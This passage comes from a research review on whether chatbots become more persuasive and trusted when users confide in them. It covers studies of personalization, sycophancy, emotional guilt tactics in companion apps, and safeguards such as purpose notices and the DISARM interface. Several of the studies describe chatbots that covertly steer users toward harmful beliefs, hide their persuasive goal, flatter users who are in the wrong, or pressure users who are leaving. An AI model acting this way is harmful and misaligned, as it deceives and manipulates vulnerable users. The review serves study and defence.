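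For half of the participants, the chatbot had a profile with their age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, household, income and values. It had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. For example, it used income and household to describe what was at stake, and age to discuss how long someone could wait for a return. The chatbot without a profile made the same case from the same evidence. Both versions knew how each person had ranked the companies and why, so the experiment measured what a profile added to the person's stated reasons.

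The share of people who changed their ranking was 35.0% without the profile and 59.2% with it. With 120 people in each group, the confidence interval for this gap of 24 percentage points runs from roughly 12 to 36. A change could go in either direction, but the profile also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the chatbot's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

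People who used the personalized chatbot noticed the personalization and said they were influenced more than people who used the chatbot without it. But they did not rate the chatbot as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so a company that monitored only customer ratings would have missed the change in their decisions.

This effect can't be compared directly with the 0.43 points, though it looks much larger. A slight change in preference can flip a ranking, especially when the options are nearly equal, while a 100-point opinion scale records how far someone moved. The participants were also ranking companies, which has lower stakes than buying shares. Still, the result matters for the woman if she has already decided to borrow and is choosing between similar loans. Personal details could be enough to steer her towards the lender that pays a commission, even if they don't persuade her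 that debt is harmless.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion using information that people had not chosen to disclose. Twenty-four participants in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. In those conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position than in the other half, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 1 to 18.

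The chatbot with sensor data was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the chatbot without data was not. On average, 92% of replies from the chatbot without data contained a question mark, compared with 68% from the chatbot with data. The more assertive style of the chatbot with data might have been persuasive even without the sensors. The experiment is therefore a better reason to run a larger one, with the same instruction in both conditions, than a basis for estimating how much sensor data adds to persuasion.

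### Donations and advertisements

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether personalization could get people to give money. Each participant received a 10-cent bonus and read six short appeals from cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately tailored to a different kind of person.

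In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each and generic appeals 11.1%. That is 23% more, but only about a quarter of a cent. The AI appeals were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why personalization worked only the second time. The human appeals changed, because the new writers addressed people like themselves, but the data do not show that this made the difference.

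All six charities also competed for the same 10 cents, so a personalized appeal could shift money from the appeal beside it without making anyone more generous. That might be enough to make personalization useful to a charity or a lender with many rivals.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized messages in paid advertisements on Meta's platforms. Three language models adapted advertisements for four demographic groups by changing the tone, adding themes that might interest the group, or emphasizing different parts of the source material. Personalization did not significantly increase engagement, and some strategies reduced it in some groups. The advertisements that appealed to people in surveys did not always do well on the platform, so studies that only ask people how persuasive a message seems may not show how well it works in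 practice.

Personalization did affect who saw the advertisements. Meta's system shifted delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%, even without instructions to target a group. So a tailored message can reach more of its intended audience even if it is no better at persuading them.

Two recent meta-analyses of targeted advertising appear to disagree. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments and found that personalized advertisements generally improved attitudes and intentions more than generic ones did. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of a narrower practice: inferring people's personality from their online activity and adapting a company's messages to it. It found negligible effects on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, it found that the whole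 process, from inference to outcome, had an effect close to zero.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, and persuading people to say they intend to buy something is easier than persuading them to buy it. The studies also test different kinds of personalization. An advertisement for running shoes can be useful to someone who runs, whatever her personality. Psychological targeting first has to infer personality correctly, and Perla and colleagues estimate that online activity predicts only about 5% of the variation in it, a correlation of about 0.22.

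In a simple model, such weak predictions remove most of the benefit. Suppose two messages work equally well on average, but the advantage of one over the other grows in proportion to a person's anxiety. If a seller who knew everyone's anxiety exactly could gain 5 points by choosing the better message for each person, a seller with predictions that correlate at 0.22 would gain about:

0.22 × 5 = 1.1 points

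If people told the seller about themselves directly, the seller would not have to guess and could avoid this loss. But better information would help little if, as Perla and colleagues found, matching a message to someone's personality hardly changes their behaviour.

### When tailoring makes a message worse

Yazan and colleagues found that an assistant could be more persuasive without personalization. They told 407 British participants about an invented city, where experts had recommended a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 then argued, in either a neutral or a warm tone, that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of the participants, it also explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and introduced the analogies with "Let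 me explain it based on your background".

In a neutral tone, the tailored explanations lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than untailored ones, though the interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 13.5 points. A warm tone with greetings, praise and emojis also reduced persuasion by about 7 points when used without tailoring. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was roughly as persuasive as one that was neither, perhaps because personal references seem more natural from a friendly speaker.

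None of this detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, including the plain chatbot, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Yazan and colleagues suggest two reasons why tailoring could have weakened the arguments, but tested neither. The references to people's backgrounds may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. They also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about flood risk, which could have diluted the relevant points.

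The investment chatbot also used personal details openly, and it became more influential. The results probably differ because someone's income and age affect which investment suits them, while a gardening analogy has no bearing on whether a flood budget is sensible. This explanation fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that personalized advertisements persuaded people by seeming relevant, and that how intrusive the advertisements seemed did not explain the effect.

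Incorrect personal details can also make a message less persuasive. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated AI-written appeals aimed at the wrong audience 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for generic ones. Aiming at the wrong audience did not significantly change ratings of the human-written appeals. The AI may have written more obviously for its assigned audience, which would make a mismatch easier to notice.

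A company that relies on guesses has to weigh this penalty against the gain. Suppose a correct detail adds 1 point to the effect of a message, and an incorrect one subtracts 3. If a share *p* of the details are correct, the average change is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3

Personalization makes a message more persuasive only when more than 75% of the details are correct, and chatbots' guesses about users are often less accurate than that. If the chatbot warns the woman that her husband will find out, and he has known for months, she may wonder what else it has wrong. The safest way to personalize is to use what people have said about themselves, which gives companies a reason to value what users disclose over what chatbots infer.

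### What the systems did not know

Someone who believes that disclosure increases influence could object that these experiments used the wrong information, such as age, party and hobbies. People confide debts, affairs and fears to chatbots, and a system might be much more persuasive if it knew those. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might change more minds than the details they used. Teeny and Matz, as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, think that tailoring to a characteristic should fail when people care little about it, and recommend using personality or moral values instead.

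The objection is fair as a description of the evidence:

| Experiment | What the system knew in advance | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion, with reasons; in some versions, political and demographic facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party, ideology | No clear gain |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, hobbies | A loss of about 7 points out of 100 in a neutral tone |
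| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, household, income, values | 24 percentage points more people changed their ranking |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate, pupil size | 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | None in one experiment, 2.6% of the bonus per appeal in the other |

Nothing in the table is a secret that someone might be ashamed of, but some of the information was better than the objection implies. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their views on the exact issue under discussion. These explanations should be more useful in a political debate than knowing that someone sleeps badly, because they show a persuader which argument to answer, but they still added less than a point.

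One explanation is that a chatbot can learn the relevant facts during the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study on predicting persuasion, offers some support for this. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday problems, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions, the chatbot secretly steered them towards a belief. The researchers then used four language models to predict from the transcripts how much each person's belief had changed.

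Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference to the predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual change in belief fell from 0.460 to 0.453 for GPT-4o and rose from 0.384 to 0.424 for DeepSeek-V3.1. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because predicting a change in belief is different from causing one. But if a profile had revealed who was easy to persuade, it should have improved the predictions more.

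These replies work less well for the woman. If she asks about an early shift and does not mention money, a chatbot without memory cannot learn about her debt from the conversation. Her debt also affects whether she needs a loan, whereas a voter's age does not affect whether a policy is wise. The investment experiment, which is closer to her situation than the political ones, found a large effect using much less intimate information. Rahman and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that tailoring the materials to readers' behaviour, demographics and psychology helped change what readers did.

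These experiments also leave out any help that her confession gives in deciding whether and when to mention a loan.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has months of a person's own conversations, or a weakness the person has confided, than when it has neither. The trial of chatbot memory in the next section lasted only five days. Engineers are nevertheless building systems that use long-term personal information to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory that records which strategies have worked on a user, and why, so that a model can adapt its persuasion over several years. Its evaluation uses a dataset of multi-year interactions, which cannot show how a real person would respond to a system that had collected information about them for that long.

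Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people in testing whether personalization persuades. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which simulations predicted that personalized chatbots would significantly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. When the researchers tried the chatbots on real people, personalization made no significant difference.

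A direct test would recruit people with long chat histories and randomly give the same model each person's own history, no history, or a stranger's. The stranger's history would show whether the details have to be true of the person, or whether any personal-sounding reply has the same effect. The number of people needed depends on the gain. Suppose that final opinions have a standard deviation of 16 points after the analysis allows for starting opinions. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, each group needs about:

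2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² ÷ gain²

Detecting a gain of 0.43 points would require about 22,000 people per group, but detecting a gain of 5 points would require only about 160. If intimate knowledge makes a chatbot much more persuasive, a modest experiment could show it. The main obstacles are privacy and the ethics of using people's confidences to influence them. Researchers could reduce the ethical problem by choosing something participants already want to do, such as booking an overdue dental appointment or opening a bank statement.

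## What repeated confiding does to trust and reliance

The woman with the credit card debts might also take the loan just because she has come to trust the chatbot she confides in. Confiding would have to make her feel closer to the chatbot, and feeling closer would have to make her more willing to act on its recommendations. Research on human relationships supports the first step, but the second is much less certain.

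### Liking the listener

*Self-disclosure and liking* (Collins and Miller, 1994) pooled earlier studies and found evidence for three effects. People who disclose intimate things tend to be better liked than people who disclose less. People disclose more to those they already like. Confiding in someone also leads people to like that person more. The last two effects can reinforce each other, because people confide more in a listener they like and then like that listener more.

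If people respond to chatbots as they do to human listeners, a user who confides in a friendly chatbot should like it more afterwards and tell it more the next time. A human listener also comes to like the person who confides. When a woman tells her sister about her debts, for example, the sister may feel closer to her and be less inclined to take advantage of her, but the company that runs a chatbot has no such feelings for the user.

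Liking someone is also different from following their advice. People can be very fond of a friend they would never ask for financial advice.

### Closeness grows with or without memory

*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey version received a summary of a long questionnaire about their income, health, values, hobbies and recent life events.

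Each day, participants chose which of seven pictures best matched their relationship with the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points between the first and fifth conversations, at about the same rate in every group. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey.

The team preregistered its main outcomes, naming them before it collected the data, and corrected those results for the number of tests. The other results are exploratory and mostly uncorrected, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

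| Outcome | Status | Change over five days | Difference with personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Preregistered | Rose in every group | None detected |
| Self-rated depth of conversation | Preregistered | Rose in every group | None detected |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
| Regret about sharing | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
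| Number of disclosures | Exploratory | Rose in every group | Rose slightly faster with memory |
| Willingness to act on advice | Exploratory | Rose in every group | Lower at first in both personalized groups |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Exploratory | Measured once | Slightly more with memory |

The suggestions came from a separate task at the end, in which people listed uses for a paperclip and believed they would earn a bonus for valid ones. An assistant offered 20 ideas, half of them impossible, such as slicing bread. People who had used a personalized chatbot accepted about as many impossible ideas as everyone else. This is reassuring, but most people don't feel strongly about the topic, and the task did not involve anything participants had confided.

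Disclosures averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. Any opinion counted as a disclosure, so a preference for red wine counted as much as a confession. Participants in the memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the others did.

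On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey, on a seven-point scale. Both personalized versions shared a set of instructions that the control version lacked, and the wording of those instructions may have caused the difference, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. This is more likely than the paper's suggestion that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, yet its users were almost as reluctant as those of the survey version. By the fifth day, the survey group had made up about half of the difference.

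Closeness and disclosure rose together, but the trial did not vary how much people confided, so this does not show that confiding made people feel closer. The topics may also have contributed. If they came in the order the paper lists them, people described an ideal relationship on the first day and a time when someone had hurt them on the fourth. That alone could make the later conversations feel deeper.

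After the five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance, even after the analysis adjusted for how comfortable they had been beforehand. The gap between chatbot and friend was 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. However, the question before the trial was about chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the question afterwards was about the one they had been using. People in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts than people in the control group were, one of the few preregistered differences between the groups.

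A longer trial also found that memory had little effect on how participants saw a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a chatbot that could see their earlier conversations. These participants noticed, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without access. But they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and saw it as only slightly more of a friend and less of a tool.

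So a chatbot probably doesn't need to remember a confession for its user to feel closer to it, since the user remembers it herself.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues' trial mainly tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship. They made five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves.

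In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Users had cooled towards the warm versions and taken to the cold ones. Yet over the month as a whole, people with warm versions were more attached:

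| Outcome, on a 0 to 100 scale | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Reliance | 2.7 points higher |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 points higher |

Sadness grew over the four weeks in every group, and faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People felt less understood over the same period. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between wanting and liking, similar to the one researchers describe in addiction.

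They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting increased while their liking for the chatbot fell. About 25% would have fallen into this group if each measure had gone up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For the combination of a warm version and emotional conversations, it was one more in every 11. Neither figure is a rate of addiction, since a slight rise in sadness over a month is far from a clinical problem.

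Most of the effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between the neutral setting and the one that produced the most attachment. A company that adjusts its chatbot to what users prefer in a first conversation would push it toward that setting, even if no one intended to make users dependent.

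### Confiding or mere exposure

People who use a chatbot every day may come to rely on it just because it is familiar. To show that confiding matters, a study has to compare people who confide in a chatbot with people who talk to the same chatbot about something else for the same amount of time. Kirk and colleagues came close to this comparison by randomly assigning people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy.

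Reliance was 8.6 points higher among those who discussed personal topics (confidence interval 6.4 to 10.9), about three times the effect of making the chatbot warm. The difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the difference in comfort with sharing personal information more than doubled. People rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the policy ones, which makes it harder to argue that they relied on the chatbot more only because it was more useful.

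However, the measure of reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it provided. Someone who has spent a week debating rail policy has few problems to bring back and little advice to act on, so some of the difference would exist even if confiding had no effect on trust. The growth over time is better evidence, because the topics differed just as much in the first week as in the fourth, but it may also reflect the time people needed to put personal advice into practice.

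Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a health, career or relationship problem and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

That figure is less striking next to the 59.5% in the hobby group. Many people seem willing to act on a chatbot's suggestion, or to say that they did, without having confided anything. The rate was 16 percentage points higher among people who discussed a problem, but the chatbot also gave them more advice, and people who have a problem want it solved. The trial did not include human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than they would a friend or a doctor.

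Luettgau and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot could see personal details, including people's answers to questions about the problem they had chosen. With the details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. The gain of 4 points is small and uncertain, with an interval from close to zero to about 8. It seems to conflict with the five-day trial, where people were less willing to act on personalized advice, but participants in that trial said what they would do, while those in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported what they had done. The chatbots also had different instructions.

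In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after journaling, especially about negative topics. A journal doesn't reply, so this suggests that the reply matters as well as the disclosure. The paper also warns that the trust behind such benefits could leave people vulnerable if somebody misused the chatbot. But it measured how people felt, not whether they became easier to influence.

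These trials therefore support a link between personal conversations and reliance, but none isolates confiding as the cause of compliance. In a better test, one group would tell a chatbot about private problems for a week while another talked to it about hobbies. Both groups would then receive the same recommendation for a savings account, half of them from the chatbot they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If confiding builds trust in a particular listener, the people who had confided should be more likely than the hobby group to open the account, but only when the familiar chatbot recommended it. If they were more likely to open it whichever chatbot recommended it, discussing their problems had probably just made them more motivated to put their lives in order.

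Trust may also have limits. *Tailored to you* cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice from an AI.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A chatbot may also gain trust by agreeing with users too readily or flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. Confiding makes this easier because users describe decisions that the chatbot can then approve of, and it usually gets only their side of the story.

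Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers on a range of personal questions. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

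In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted their chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

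This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can gain trust and change what people intend to do in the same personal conversation. But the experiment compared two chatbots and had no group that thought about the conflict alone, so some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. It also measured intentions after one conversation, and the researchers deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts.

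Flattery had much the same effect on people's judgements whether the researchers told them a reply came from a person or an AI. A flattering friend could therefore do similar harm. But the models flattered people more often than human advisers did, and they are available to everyone at any hour.

The effect on the woman's other relationships may matter more to her than the extra trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint version) reports that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider how they might see it. If she writes that she is hiding the debts to protect her husband, a chatbot that praises her for this makes her less likely to tell him, and he is the person best placed to question the loan. She would then rely on the chatbot more because she had fewer people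 to ask, even if her trust in it had not changed.

### Guilt at the moment of leaving

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, pressure users directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting that it had more to tell them. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye, so the audit is good evidence of how the apps behave early on, but not of how they respond to someone who has confided in them for months.

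De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure may overstate the effect, because people who get an ordinary reply to their goodbye probably do very little afterwards, so even a 14-fold increase could be a short delay.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. These results fit poorly with the idea that trust makes people comply, because participants briefly did what the chatbot wanted while thinking less of it. A company selling a loan might gain from this brief compliance, but one that depends on people confiding for years could lose by it.

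De Freitas and colleagues found that people were more likely to say goodbye explicitly after longer conversations, and in the longest ones more than half did. This favours the company, because the most engaged users most often give its app an opportunity to pressure them when they leave.

### People in distress

Most of these trials recruited from the general population, and the researchers took care to avoid harm. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out unsafe advice before anyone saw it, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout the month. The trials' average results show how ordinary adults respond to fairly safe chatbots, and may be a poor guide to the effects on someone who is deeply in debt, is hardly sleeping and has told nobody.

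A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 5% of users are in serious distress, and that confiding makes them 30 percentage points more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. For everyone else it adds 1 point. The average effect is:

0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45 points

A trial with 1,000 people would include about 50 in distress, or 25 in each of two groups. The margin of error on the difference between those groups would be about plus or minus 28 percentage points. Researchers could easily miss the effect on the people it matters most for, and conclude that confiding makes little difference.

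In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice, but 62% still said they had. This was only an association, and advice about a severe problem is often harder to carry out. The result doesn't support the idea that people become more compliant as their problems get worse. But since most of this group reported following the advice, bad advice could do a great deal of damage even if distress doesn't make people more likely to follow it.

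Confiding did not clearly help people's mental health either. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to well-being from discussing a problem rather than hobbies. In the month-long trial, people who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the personal conversations did no harm and the policy discussions may have done some good. That comparison was not randomized, so it is not conclusive.

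Making chatbots less warm could also hurt some users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

The worst reported cases, including the deaths of young users that have led to lawsuits, involve much heavier use than any of these trials. Individual cases can't show how often such harm happens or how much of it a chatbot caused. Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a flattering chatbot for six months. They could study existing heavy users before and after a company changed its chatbot's behavior, but they would need the company's records and the users' consent.

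## Warnings, interfaces and model behaviour as safeguards

Safeguards could have protected the woman with the credit card debts at several points. A warning might have stopped her from typing the debts into the chatbot, and a memory setting might have kept them out of the conversation three weeks later. A notice beside the loan recommendation could have made it less persuasive, and a rule that the model followed could have prevented it. The best evidence is about notices, which leave people free to confide and are meant to make persuasive messages less effective.

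### Labelling the machine or its purpose

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. A week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 British adults for their opinion of one of 60 policies, before and after a conversation of two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Participants knew only that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy.

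The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw a card for at least ten seconds before the conversation, stating that their partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout. The third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that the chatbot was meant to hide its goal. The chatbot was not told which notice people had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

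| Notice | People | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 497 | 6.3 |

In the main analysis, stating the intent reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The label alone changed persuasion by only 0.06 points compared with no notice, and the data rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

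People who knew the chatbot's intent argued with it more in their heads, found it more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale. They didn't get angrier or leave sooner. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge several limits. The notice combined the intent, the method and the instruction to conceal, so the experiment can't show which mattered. They tested one model with one style of persuasion on British adults, and chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before. The effect may wear off as people get used to such notices. Participants had to stay for two rounds, whereas people approached by a real campaign could ignore it. Because an operator could misstate a chatbot's purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such notices should be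 binding and open to audit.

There was no control group without persuasion, so the rises in the table may include some change that the chatbot didn't cause. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, which would be another case of social desirability bias.

The result is still encouraging for the woman's case. She would learn nothing from an AI label because she knows she is talking to a machine. But she came for advice about sleep and has no reason to suspect a sales pitch, so a notice that the chatbot has instructions to promote one lender's loan would give her new information. Such a notice might work better for her than it did in the experiment, where people already knew they were hearing from a campaign.

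### Flagging tactics as they occur

A notice before the conversation doesn't show users which sentences are meant to steer them. In October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that does. They asked 488 American adults to seek advice from a chatbot on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly steered them towards something harmful. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

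About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used the interface, DISARM, which interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative and to give a short tutorial. After that, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When participants clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on them and stated the hidden motive it might serve. A summary, modelled on a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far.

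In the ordinary window, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. With DISARM they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The adjusted difference was 12.1 points, with an interval from about 8 to 16. People who used DISARM also rated the chatbot's good intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group.

The evidence that their behaviour changed is weaker. They said they were less likely to act on the advice (*d* = 0.52), but this difference was smaller than the drop in how ethical they thought the chatbot was (*d* = 0.85), and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. About 40% went along with the chatbot without resistance, 28% disputed its claims or reasoning, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. The researchers didn't classify the other group's messages, so it's unclear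 whether the interface made people push back more. Participants also couldn't end the conversation early, because the experiment required at least seven messages.

The larger obstacle is that DISARM didn't detect manipulation. It displayed the tactic and motive that the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply. When the team tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them (kappa of 0.11 at most). A company could build such an interface for its own chatbot, but a fraudster won't disclose the tactics and motives behind a chatbot's replies.

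The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether mistaken flags would make people reject good advice. Everyone who saw the tags had also seen the warning, so the warning may have provided most of the protection, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result would suggest. If so, a single sentence about the chatbot's motive might protect people nearly as well as tags on every reply, and be much easier to provide.

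### Warnings before a message leaves

Other tools try to reduce disclosure itself. Nezhad and colleagues observed ten computer science students using a simulated ChatGPT, then had the same students return for another session with a privacy panel. When a student pressed "send", the panel held back the message if it contained a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. It offered to remove each detail, replace it with a fake one or make it vaguer, but the student could also send the message unchanged.

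Nine students tried to send such details. Three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all. Four also began to cut details by hand before sending. They tended to keep whatever they thought the chatbot needed for a good answer. Everyone used the version with the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change.

The panel was designed not to flag some sensitive information, and only one student looked for what it had left out. Four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number, or realized the panel might have missed something, but did nothing. A warning about some details may therefore leave people thinking the rest are safe.

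A tool that looks for names and addresses would have missed the woman's message, "I owe £14,000 and sleep four hours a night", because it contains neither. If she had logged in to her account, removing her name wouldn't have hidden her from the company either. A panel that flagged debt and sleep would catch the message, but those are the facts she wants help with. Such tools are best at removing details the task doesn't need, such as the social security number in a pasted contract.

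People also need specific suggestions. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject that can be embarrassing to discuss honestly. Afterwards, one group submitted the transcript without being able to edit it, a second could edit it freely first, and a third could edit it and also received AI suggestions for removing or blurring identifying details.

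The AI suggestions led people to cut identifying details by 41%. Free editing increased these details by about 3%, because some people added to their answers. Yet both groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, with average ratings of 4.1 and 3.9 out of 5. Being able to edit can evidently make people feel in control without reducing what they disclose. Those who had disclosed the most removed a smaller share of what they had disclosed (36%) than those who had disclosed the least (62%).

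These edits came after the interview, so they limited what the researchers would keep, not what people told the chatbot. The participants may not have considered the deleted details very private, since everyone agreed when Li, Xiao and Li asked to keep the original transcripts too.

Neither trial involved a chatbot that was trying to extract information. Zhan and colleagues, who built chatbots for that purpose, recommend teaching users about the risks, giving them protective tools and auditing the apps. Their results suggest that audits are more promising than teaching, because people who noticed that the blunter chatbots were risky still disclosed a great deal to them.

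### Who uses the memory controls

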